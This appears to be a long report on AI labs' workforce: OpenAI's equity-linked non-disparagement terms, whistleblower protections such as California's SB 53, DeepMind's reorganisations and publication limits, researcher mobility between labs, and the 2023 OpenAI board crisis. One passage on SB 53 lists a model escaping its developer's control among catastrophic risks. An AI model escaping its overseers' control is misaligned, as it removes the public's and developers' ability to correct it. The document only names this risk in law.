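Until May 2024, OpenAI used its employees' equity to discourage them from criticising it after they left. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that month that the company asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them for life from criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

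OpenAI could threaten even vested equity because its staff held their equity as units in a company it had set up for that purpose. That company's founding documents allowed OpenAI to reduce a leaver's vested units to zero unless the leaver signed a release within 60 days. OpenAI could also exclude people from tender offers, which would have left them with units they could not sell. Documents Piper later published showed that OpenAI gave some leavers only seven days to decide and resisted when they asked for more time to consult a lawyer.

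Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level ability. He refused to sign the agreement, although he believed that this meant giving up equity worth about $1.7 million, or roughly 85 percent of his family's net worth by his estimate. Because he hadn't signed, he was free to mention the sacrifice in public, and he did. People who had signed could not explain why they were silent, so only someone willing to lose the money was likely to reveal the arrangement.

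The day after Piper's first article, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents from April 2023 that contained the provision and Altman's signature. He may well have signed them without reading every clause, but managers below him certainly knew how to use this one.

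Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. Kokotajlo kept his equity. OpenAI also released former employees from their non-disparagement terms, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them.

OpenAI had commercial reasons to back down so quickly. Candidates would value an offer much less if they thought the company could cancel their shares years later, so once the term became public, it threatened recruitment while rivals were competing hard for the same people. The episode is weaker evidence that employees can generally defeat such terms. Many people had signed before Kokotajlo refused, and nobody knows what they would otherwise have said.

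A similar dispute reached Google DeepMind in November 2026. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026), which draws on Washington Post reporting, describes how many of its London staff had accepted a non-disparagement clause as a condition of being hired, and dozens joined an internal discussion about it. One said that even if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". Google says that it does not apply the clause to former employees and has changed its contracts for new staff, but researchers want it to amend the old contracts too, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). If Google does not intend to enforce the old clause, it would lose little by deleting it.

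### What whistleblower law protects

No contract can lawfully silence an employee about everything. British law voids any term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, which can concern a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety. But workers who go to the press must meet much stricter conditions than those who go to their employer or a regulator.

American law mostly protects people who report lawbreaking. Under federal rules, companies may not stop staff from reporting securities violations to the regulator, and employees of listed companies have further protection if they report suspected fraud against shareholders. Anthropic's staff gained that protection when the company listed in November 2026. These laws do little for a researcher who thinks a model is dangerous but legal to release.

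California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, fills part of this gap. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They may not punish or silence a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident involving certain dangers, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

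An employee can take such a concern to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it to report a concern. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

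SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a training team who notices something alarming may not qualify, and a contractor who tests models does not. The law also offers little protection to someone worried about a serious harm below the catastrophic threshold.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader, bipartisan federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025, but Congress has not passed it. It would cover employees and contractors across the industry. They could report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security even if no one had broken a law, and companies could not use contracts to take away that right. Workers who won a case under the law could get their jobs back and twice their lost pay.

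SB 53 and the federal bill protect reports to officials or within the company. Neither would protect a researcher who takes a concern about a lawful but dangerous project to a journalist. The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter had asked the labs to permit such disclosures as a last resort.

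## How does competition for researchers change what labs do?

Labs also compete for researchers by changing how they work, including who runs each team, how they divide computing power and what staff can publish. A change that attracts some researchers can drive others away. Google DeepMind is the best-documented case, although most of its changes began as a response to rivals' products and only later affected whom it could hire and keep.

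### Google DeepMind's turn to Gemini

DeepMind became known for giving teams years to work on a single scientific problem and then publishing the results. That began to change after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and Google's management declared a "code red". In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other leading AI lab, and a year later it moved more of its model-building teams into the merged lab. In *Building for our AI future*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the changes would simplify decisions and speed up work.

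Gemini became the merged lab's main task. Teams working on Gemini products got more resources than teams doing research, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 had thought they were joining a research lab, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had also made it harder to publish research. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Strategically important papers on generative AI faced a tougher review and an embargo of up to six months. ITdaily adds that managers blocked some papers altogether, including comparisons that made Gemini look bad and work exposing weaknesses in other companies' systems. DeepMind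 replied that it still shared a great deal of research.

According to ITdaily, the rules led some researchers to quit, and one scientist called being unable to publish a "career killer". It is much less clear that the rules explain DeepMind's wider losses. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan only that DeepMind's figures worsened at about the same time. Meta's hiring campaign also began that summer, and equity in OpenAI and Anthropic was becoming more attractive. Most of the people who recently left DeepMind joined rivals that are about as secretive.

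DeepMind reorganised its science teams too. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had reassigned most of AlphaFold's original authors over the previous year. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, they moved to Gemini projects, enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics, or to Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science programme, said that the lab had spent nine years pursuing "grand challenges", each with a concrete goal, and that this strategy had "evolved". The lab now also builds Gemini-based systems to help scientists with many different problems.

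John Jumper's last job at Google was in Code Strike, an internal group the company created to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in coding. He and Jonas Adler joined it earlier in 2026, and within months both were leaving for Anthropic. Jumper, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, may not have wanted to spend his time on coding tools, but he hasn't said so, and he may have volunteered.

Outside scientists saw nothing strange in the breakup of the AlphaFold team. Debora Marks, a computational biologist at Harvard, said she would have done the same once the work was finished. DeepMind told Scientific American that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier, so Jumper's exit is unlikely to have caused them.

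Estimates of how much of the AlphaFold team has left Google also vary. The Financial Times estimated that nearly a quarter of the AlphaFold papers' full-time DeepMind authors had left, while Zeki counted 45 percent for the AlphaFold2 paper. Zeki may have included people who moved to Isomorphic, which belongs to Alphabet but is a separate company.

Zeki's data show that over the year to August 2026, DeepMind gained ground in machine learning for science and in robotics but lost ground in language models, the field it had prioritized. The data therefore don't support the idea that scientists in general are abandoning the lab. This also suggests that some people probably left because Google was behind in language models, not because it focused too much on that field.

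In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), DeepMind staff cited both that reason and exhaustion. One engineer had been working 60-hour weeks for a long time. Google offered some people large retention bonuses, but these did not reduce the hours. Putting more people and chips into Gemini might keep researchers who want to work on the best model, but it might also give those who came for science another reason to leave.

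### The changes of August 2026

On August 5, 2026, Demis Hassabis handed day-to-day control of DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu and became Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu runs the lab as a senior vice-president reporting to Pichai, so DeepMind no longer has its own chief executive. His responsibilities include Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app, according to 9to5Google (2026).

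Jeff Dean and three colleagues left the same afternoon to found Discovery Loop, a start-up that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Constantin (2026) points out in *Google DeepMind shakeup* that Dean and one of those colleagues, Oriol Vinyals, were Gemini's two remaining co-leads, and that both quit on the day Google named its new boss. The third co-lead, Noam Shazeer, had announced his move to OpenAI less than seven weeks earlier.

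The departures probably did not cost Hassabis his job, although Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) lists them among the pressures on Google. The handover had started long before. Kavukcuoglu became chief AI architect and began reporting directly to Pichai in June 2025, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). A DeepMind engineer told Nolan that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for a while. Pichai's memo, quoted in ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*, mentions long discussions with Hassabis about a new role. A chief executive would probably write that in any case, but the earlier changes make it more believable.

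The delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro may have contributed to both the exits and the reorganisation. Google had promised the model for June 2026 and still hadn't released it in August. Three engineers blamed the delays on Google's failure to prioritise coding. A late model gives ambitious researchers a reason to leave and management a reason to reorganise, so both can happen without one causing the other. One engineer told Nolan that Google usually responds to underperformance with a huge reorganisation.

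Staff also saw the change as a transfer of power from London to California, which Google denies. A Bloomberg column summarised in The Week's *Google* (2026) reports that people close to DeepMind suspect a falling-out among the leaders, but gives no details.

PYMNTS's *Google's Longtime AI Strategist Leaving to Launch Own Company* reports Dean's explanation that the four founders had been discussing the idea and "got excited". He also said that outside a public company they could make choices that weren't purely in its financial interest, according to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Neither reason has much to do with Google's troubles. Google invested in the start-up at the outset and has agreed to provide its computing power for at least a year, according to GeekWire's *The startup idea that convinced a UW computer science legend*. The investment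 gives Google a stake in whatever they build, which it doesn't get when someone joins OpenAI.

The departures did not stop Google's models from improving. In August the head of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, told Nolan that Google trailed several rivals. On October 28 Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon, then open only to selected users, first on its index. But Google said it had begun training Gemini 4 before Dean and Vinyals left, so they may deserve some of the credit.

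### Computing power, titles and new teams

Meta reorganised itself more than Google did to attract people. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta Superintelligence Labs would have "by far the greatest compute per researcher". He told The Information that recruits used to ask about the scope of their job, but now wanted the fewest people reporting to them and the most chips. His post also served as a job advertisement, and outsiders can't check how many chips each recruit got. OpenAI had made a similar offer in 2023, when it promised a fifth of its computing power to a new safety team.

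Meta also lost some of its existing staff because of the new unit. In October 2025 the company cut about 600 jobs from its older AI teams but spared the unit's expensive recruits. Yann LeCun, who had founded Meta's original AI research lab in 2013, announced the next month that he was leaving to start a company. He later complained to the Financial Times that Alexandr Wang, who had become his boss, had no research experience. LeCun had also argued for years that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, so Meta's focus on them might have led him to leave whoever was in charge.

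Chinese companies have changed their leadership to get people with the right experience. Zhu Wenjia, an engineer with a background in search, recommendation and advertising, ran ByteDance's Seed division until the company replaced him with Wu Yonghui, a former vice-president of research at Google DeepMind. 智能涌现 reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, spent eight months persuading Wu to join. Tencent put Yao Shunyu and Tian Yonglong, two well-known researchers from Silicon Valley, in charge of teams as soon as they arrived.

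Less senior researchers also care how a company organises its work. One ByteDance researcher turned down a competitor because the job combined image understanding with part of a vision model, which he thought was too scattered for anyone to do well. He told the recruiter to call back once the company had fixed its structure. A doctoral student in Shanghai was about to accept one start-up's offer when another, which had ties to a university, recruited him by arranging an academic post.

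### Secrecy

DeepMind introduced its embargo to stop competitors from benefiting from its papers, but competitors can still hire the people who wrote them. Rivals gain more by hiring from a lab that publishes less, since they have few other ways to learn its methods. Secrecy may therefore encourage poaching, which in turn makes labs want to be secretive.

Some labs also limit what their own staff can learn from one another. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI researchers working on the o1 model had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in shared offices. Dario Amodei said on a podcast in 2023 that Anthropic restricts how many people know about each of its most valuable training improvements. These limits reduce what a departing researcher can take to a rival. But the Financial Times described OpenAI's precautions mainly as a defence against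 spies, particularly from China, so departures may have been a secondary concern.

Safe Superintelligence has tried to make its staff harder to poach. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the company discourages employees from naming it on LinkedIn, where recruiters look for candidates. The company also has interviewees leave their phones in a container that blocks signals.

These precautions can slow research, because someone who can't see a colleague's failed experiment may repeat it. The same happens between companies. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* argues that private research has slowed the exchange of ideas that once helped the field grow.

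### How leavers carry methods between rivals

Economists use the term "learning by hiring" for a company picking up methods from the people it recruits. Jasjit Singh and Ajay Agrawal tested the idea with patents in 2011. They counted how often companies cited an inventor's old patents before and after hiring her, and compared this with citations to similar patents from inventors the companies had not hired. Citations to the recruit's patents more than tripled, but almost half the increase came from the recruit citing her own work, and much of the rest came from her close collaborators. The recruit's role in these citations did not decline quickly.

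Know-how therefore seems to stay mostly with the person who brought it, so a lab may lose much of what it paid for if a recruit leaves. Moving can also hurt a recruit's performance. Boris Groysberg and colleagues found in 2008 that star stock analysts performed worse for at least five years after changing employers, and that the drop was larger for those who moved alone. If AI researchers are similar, labs have good reason to hire them in groups.

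In *AI Spillover is Different*, Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) used more than 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to track AI workers' moves among over 16,000 American companies. Companies became more productive when they hired AI staff from others that had invested heavily in AI. The gain was two to three times as large as the equivalent gain from hiring ordinary information technology (IT) staff. An earlier study that they cite put the gain from IT hiring at 20 to 30 percent of what the original employers earned on their own investment.

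Companies gained a lot from recruits whose previous employers had few layers of management and a habit of rapid experimentation, but little from other recruits. Because growing companies may attract more AI workers, the study also used differences in how strictly states enforce non-competes to isolate the effect of hiring. Most of the companies studied are very different from frontier labs, but the labs experiment constantly, so people who leave them may have even more to teach a new employer.

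The training "recipes" that researchers carry between Chinese labs cover model size, data mix, training approach and the small tricks that make a run succeed, according to 智能涌现. A complete experiment on a large model can cost more than 100 million yuan (about $15 million), so a recruit who knows which experiments failed can save a competitor a lot of money. One recruiter estimated that only about 200 people in China can lead a large pre-training run.

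Cheng Ye'an moved from one such lab, Zhipu, to another, Moonshot AI, in 2026. He had been a core contributor to Zhipu's GLM-4.5 model, and Moonshot's technical report on its K3 model lists him as an author. He mainly worked on the later stages of training that teach a model to write software as an agent, a strength of Zhipu's. As with Zhou Chang's move from Alibaba to ByteDance, the timing and subject are consistent with him bringing knowledge to his new employer, but the report doesn't identify a specific method he brought. Zhipu had released GLM-4.5 and described how it trained the model, so Moonshot could have learned a good deal without hiring anyone.

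### Safety commitments as a recruiting advantage

Anthropic has used safety in recruiting more than any other lab. Amodei's theory, which he calls the "race to the top", is that if a lab that behaves well attracts better researchers, its rivals have to copy it or lose theirs. On Lex Fridman's podcast in November 2024, he gave the example of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. He said this research drew people to Anthropic before it had any commercial use, and that he asked recruits to tell the labs they had turned down why they chose Anthropic. Other labs then set up interpretability teams.

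But rivals had other reasons to take up interpretability. OpenAI already had a team working on it before the team's leader, Chris Olah, left and helped found Anthropic. Neel Nanda, who leads similar work at DeepMind, previously worked with Olah at Anthropic. Researchers who change labs can therefore spread safety methods just as they spread training methods.

A lab can also lose safety researchers when it relaxes a commitment. Nolan reports that Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on DeepMind's safety team, resigned in June 2026 over Google's deal to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks.

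It is hard to tell how many people joined Anthropic for its safety record, because its fast-rising equity was also a reason to join. One partial test came in February 2026, when Time reported that Anthropic had dropped a pledge not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. Within four months, Andrej Karpathy and John Jumper had both announced that they were joining. The change evidently didn't deter everyone, although neither man had worked mainly on safety.

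### Does mobility speed up the race?

The leading lab's lead shrinks when researchers take its methods to rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, explains why this might be dangerous. In its model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

Suppose two teams both know who is ahead, and each thinks the other's victory would be as bad as a disaster. On a scale where 1 means full precautions, a team with a lead of 0.6 will set its precautions at 0.6, because if it took any more, the other team could overtake it while still taking a few precautions of its own. If researchers who leave the leading team then help the other team halve the gap, the leader cuts its precautions to 0.3. The danger also rises when teams know more about each other's progress, and researchers who leave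 carry that information too.

The effect on safety depends largely on whether a lab with a big lead would use it to be careful. Google did something like this in 2021, when it held back LaMDA, a capable chatbot, and it began to hurry only after ChatGPT appeared. But it may have been protecting its reputation and its search business as much as the public. Another company might use a large lead to make more money, and if nobody could leave with its know-how, outsiders would have little choice but to trust it.

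Researchers who distrust their employer can also go to another lab. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and set their own rules, and Jan Leike later joined them to continue his work on controlling AI. But the founders' departure gave OpenAI a close competitor, and both companies now have to worry about falling behind.

There is fairly good evidence that researchers moving between labs narrows the leads labs have over each other, since labs pay enormous sums largely for what recruits know, and most of the prominent people who move work on making models more capable. The effect on the speed of the race is less certain, because published papers and openly released models also spread methods, and spending on chips probably matters more than any one recruit. If ideas reach competitors within months, each lab also has less reason to pay for new ones, though there is no sign of this in the labs' research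 budgets so far.

The safety benefit of competition for researchers depends on the few labs they can move to. A safety-minded researcher who wants to keep working on the most capable models needs a frontier lab that is more careful than the one she is leaving. That lab also has to keep up with its rivals, so it has a reason to hurry too.

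## How did OpenAI's staff reverse their board's decision in 2023?

Researchers can use job offers from other companies to put pressure on their own lab. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff did this in November 2023, threatening to leave for Microsoft after the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

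### The board's power and its reasons

In 2023 the nonprofit OpenAI, Inc. controlled the organisation, including the business that sold ChatGPT. The nonprofit's board had six directors. Altman, Greg Brockman (the chairman and president) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked at the company. The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo (who ran the question-and-answer site Quora), Tasha McCauley (a technology entrepreneur) and Helen Toner (a researcher at Georgetown University). The independent directors held no equity in OpenAI, and neither Microsoft nor any other investor had a board seat.

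OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of the directors remove any of the others without warning or a formal meeting. Four votes out of six were enough, so the three independent directors needed only Sutskever's. He said in a deposition in October 2025 that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, but that it was not feasible while most of the board was friendly with Altman. It became feasible after three directors left during 2023.

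Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo at the independent directors' request and sent it to them as a disappearing email because he worried it would leak. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Most of the screenshots he used as evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer.

The public heard almost none of this at the time. In its November 17 announcement, OpenAI (2023) said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no other reason and no examples. Many of the details came out later through a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026.

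McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Court filings reviewed by GeekWire show that she and Toner learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. Altman replied that the board had discussed a chat product for months, but acknowledged that he probably hadn't emailed the directors about that release. Toner had already said in 2024 that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes and failed to tell it that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. In court, Altman denied trying to deceive anyone and spoke of "misunderstandings", California Insider reported.

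### Friday to Sunday

The directors told Murati on Thursday night that she would become interim chief executive. At noon on Friday, November 17, they told Altman he was fired. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, had only a few minutes' notice. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to remain an employee. He resigned within hours, and so did Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, and two other senior researchers, Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor. That weekend, before Microsoft had publicly offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign too.

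On Saturday the investors, led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, pressed for Altman's return. The Verge reported that the directors agreed in principle to resign and take him back, but let a deadline pass. According to The New Yorker, Altman was organising his own campaign from home with the communications consultant Chris Lehane and Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky. McCauley testified that the directors heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup".

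OpenAI's executives warned the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return. Toner answered that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. That was a defensible view for a director of a nonprofit set up to make AI safe rather than to keep a business alive, but employees learned from it that a director might accept the loss of their jobs and equity. Sutskever, who was at the meeting, said in his deposition that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that these were not among them.

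The directors looked for another way to keep OpenAI running. That weekend they discussed a merger that would put Anthropic's leaders in charge. Drew reported from Sutskever's deposition that Anthropic was excited at first but soon raised practical obstacles, and the idea went no further. Sutskever hated the plan and remembered the other directors as much more supportive. Microsoft might have been able to stop it anyway, because its 2019 investment gave it approval rights over any merger. Two outside candidates for chief executive, Nat Friedman and Alexandr Wang, reportedly turned the job down.

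Altman and Brockman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate, and Murati wanted to rehire both. Instead, the directors replaced her that night with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Dozens of employees announced that they were quitting. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, then said that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research subsidiary there and that any of their colleagues could join them.

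Microsoft had been preparing since Saturday to take on OpenAI's staff. By that evening, its lawyers had the papers ready to register a company called Microsoft RAI Inc. as soon as the state office opened on Monday. Nadella later confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated the cost of absorbing the staff at roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested equity. That is about $32 million for each of OpenAI's 770 or so employees.

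### The letter and the settlement

On Monday, November 20, staff began circulating an open letter to the board. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reprints it in full. The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join the Microsoft subsidiary, and that they would do so "imminently" unless every current director resigned and the board appointed two new lead independent directors and reinstated Altman and Brockman. They also complained that the directors had never provided written evidence for the board's allegations, despite many requests.

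Sutskever signed the employees' letter. He had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier, but he now wrote on X that he deeply regretted his part in it and would do everything he could to reunite the company, according to CBS News' *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to quit unless Sam Altman is reinstated*. Staff had been pressing him all weekend. He said in 2025 that he had not worried about losing his own equity, and that before the dismissal he had expected employees not to feel strongly either way. His change of side embarrassed the other directors, but D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still held three of the four remaining board seats.

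Those three held out through Monday. They were ready to test whether employees would quit, according to a person close to the negotiations cited in *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. By then investors were exploring legal action, and customers were asking Anthropic and Cohere, another AI company, about switching. Shear had promised to hire an independent investigator to report within 30 days. He also threatened to resign unless the board showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a DeepLearning.AI account of the crisis.

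On Tuesday Altman texted with Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, about possible new directors. Nadella opposed two of the names, Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. According to GeekWire, he testified in 2026 that he had objected because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He also testified that Altman and other insiders had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. OpenAI announced the settlement late Tuesday night in San Francisco, when it was already Wednesday on the East Coast, so some accounts date Altman's return to November 21 and others to November 22.

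### How many people signed?

Reported signature counts differ mainly because people kept signing all day on Monday. Neowin reported nearly 500 from a staff of more than 700, and CBS News reported more than 500 from about 770. *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit* (Zahn, 2023) gave nearly 600. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported more than 700, and the Financial Times had 747 of 770 by the end of the day. Writers also often cite 745. Either way, the final share was about 97 percent.

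Nobody has explained the difference of two, though duplicate names or signatures from contractors could account for it. Reporters relied on copies of the letter or on insiders' accounts, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) noted that the Associated Press could not confirm that every signature came from an employee.

The early signatures are probably more informative than the late ones. The first few hundred people to sign were taking a risk, or at least making a choice. By Monday evening only about 25 people had not signed, and they had to wonder what their colleagues would think if Altman came back.

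### What made the directors give way?

Investors were angry from the first day, but they had no votes. They pressed for Altman's return throughout the weekend, and the directors appointed Shear anyway. The investors' threats to sue may have worried the directors more. In December, Toner told the Wall Street Journal that a company lawyer had warned the board it would breach its legal duties if OpenAI fell apart. She considered this an attempt at intimidation and believed the directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission.

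The threat of mass resignation was harder to resist, and Microsoft's offer of jobs made it much stronger. Toner testified in 2026 that the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how to pursue the mission and "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" (Luciano-Adams, 2026). Within days of the settlement, Fortune (2023) had similarly credited the end of the crisis to the threat of a brain drain and Nadella's job guarantee.

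An employee who quits alone has to find a new job and give up her colleagues, her project and probably her unvested equity. Microsoft offered to hire all of OpenAI's staff together, and it already had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so they could probably have continued much of the same work.

Microsoft's offer also changed what the directors could achieve by holding out. If the staff had scattered, the directors could at least have believed they had slowed down a company they did not trust. But if the staff moved to Microsoft together, they would build the same kind of systems under Altman, with no nonprofit board overseeing them. A director who cared only about safety could reasonably decide that taking Altman back was less bad.

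Nadella was protecting Microsoft's investment. He testified that he had feared a mass exit and wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, according to Courthouse News Service. He would have preferred them to stay at OpenAI, so the offer served him even if nobody accepted it.

The employees also had a strong financial reason to want Altman back. Thrive Capital and possibly others were about to buy staff shares in a tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The deal was due to close in early December, but the buyers had not yet sent the money, and Fortune (2023) called it "as good as dead" without Altman. It went ahead after he returned. The independent directors owned no shares, so the sale is a much better explanation for why staff signed than for why the board gave way.

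Many employees also liked Altman, or at least trusted him more than directors they hardly knew. Noam Brown, a research scientist, posted that everyone at OpenAI was united and that this was "not a civil war". Most senior managers were on the same side. Murati signed, and she and two other executives, Jason Kwon and Brad Lightcap, had been pushing for a new board since the weekend. Employees who signed were therefore agreeing with nearly everyone who could promote or dismiss them, which is unusual for a staff petition.

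Some employees later said they had felt pressured to sign the letter, according to a Business Insider report cited by Wccftech. Toner has said that many people feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. Neither source gives a number, and Toner was defending her own decision to remove Altman, but such pressure is plausible because executives and close colleagues had already signed.

The directors made all of this worse by explaining so little. They gave 770 employees one sentence about candour to justify a decision that disrupted their work and threatened their savings. Murati had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, and Sutskever had written it up in a memo, yet both signed a letter complaining that the board had provided no written evidence. The directors may have kept the memo private partly to protect Murati, who would have been easy to identify as its main source.

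### Was the threat a bluff?

About two weeks after Altman's return, Business Insider reported that many of the signatories had not wanted to work at Microsoft. They thought the company was slow and bureaucratic and expected to lose money and perks by moving. According to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*, a former employee who was still in touch with staff called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". Another source said that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that millions of dollars were at stake.

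The few employees who said they had never meant to leave spoke anonymously, after they had won, and may have been less sure on the Monday. Their claims are still believable, because the letter's signatories wrote only that they "may" resign, which did not commit them to leaving.

Employees who disliked the idea of joining Microsoft could still have meant to leave OpenAI. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, publicly offered to match any OpenAI researcher's pay, and Mustafa Suleyman invited them to Inflection. In TechTarget's *Altman to return after OpenAI employees threaten mass exodus*, labour-market analysts disagreed about how many would have left. Josh Bersin expected most of the staff to go to Anthropic, Google, Salesforce or a start-up unless a new chief executive quickly inspired them. David Foote expected many to stay and only a few to take other offers. None of the analysts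 doubted that people who left would find work.

OpenAI took the threat of departures seriously and locked its researchers' laptops during the crisis for fear that they would copy its code, according to Albergotti (2023). Several of its best researchers had also resigned on the first night, with no letter and no promise of a job, so the directors knew that at least some people were willing to leave.

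The threat could succeed even if most signatories were bluffing. If only a third of them had left, OpenAI would have lost about 250 people, probably including many of those who knew most about training its models. Each departure would also have given the others more reason to go. Suppose 100 people would leave whatever happened, 200 more would leave once 100 had gone, and another 300 would leave once 300 had gone. The first 100 departures would then lead to 500 more.

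The directors could not tell which signatories would really leave unless they refused the letter's demands. If they refused and the signatories left, they would be in charge of an organisation with no staff, angry investors and a main supplier of computing power that had just hired its researchers. Refusing might have worked. Shear had been in the job for only two days, and a few weeks of calm and some evidence for the board's decision might have kept more people than the letter implied. But once Microsoft had made its offer, the board had very little time to try this.

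### What the staff won

The employees got most of what they had asked for.

| What the signatories demanded | What happened in November 2023 |
| --- | --- |
| All current directors resign | Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, but D'Angelo stayed |
| Two new lead independent directors, such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd | Taylor became chairman and the economist Larry Summers joined, but Hurd did not |
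| Altman and Brockman return | Both got their jobs back, but neither got a seat on the board |

Altman and Brockman had pushed to keep their board seats but gave way. Altman also agreed to an investigation into the events around his dismissal. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded in March 2024 that his conduct "did not mandate removal". He then rejoined the board along with three new directors, including Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation whom Nadella had suggested in November 2023.

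OpenAI never published a full account of the inquiry. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that there was no written report, although many employees and executives had expected one. Altman said the new directors had received oral briefings, but someone involved disputed this. The new board showed the staff little more evidence than the old board, which they had criticized for withholding it.

A week after Altman's return, a senior employee told Albergotti and a colleague that staff were happy to have him back but "still in the dark about a lot of things". Some employees had started looking for jobs at other AI companies even after learning he would return. Staff gained no lasting say in how OpenAI was run, since the settlement gave them neither a board seat nor a vote on who should lead the company.

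### Two ways of reading the crisis

Most employees and investors at the time thought the staff had saved OpenAI from directors who had made a terrible mistake. Vinod Khosla, an early investor, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'", according to Fortune (2023). Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its members worry about dangerous AI. Nadella told the court that the situation was "amateur city" and that he could not get a straight answer out of the board. Both men had billions of dollars at stake, personally or through their companies, but Sutskever's deposition supports a good part of their criticism. He said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. He also admitted that much of his memo relied on what Murati had told him, and that he had not checked her account with the other people it named.

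Others think that employees and investors together disabled the one safeguard built to resist them. McCauley testified that she had joined a board "structured to resist pressure from investors". David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said that a nonprofit's board may properly fire a chief executive who is not advancing its mission, which is what these directors thought they were doing. Fortune (2023) wrote on November 22 that "the money won", and predicted that OpenAI would move further from its safety-first roots. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* argued that most of the staff had simply preferred to work at an ordinary start-up, where their equity would be worth millions.

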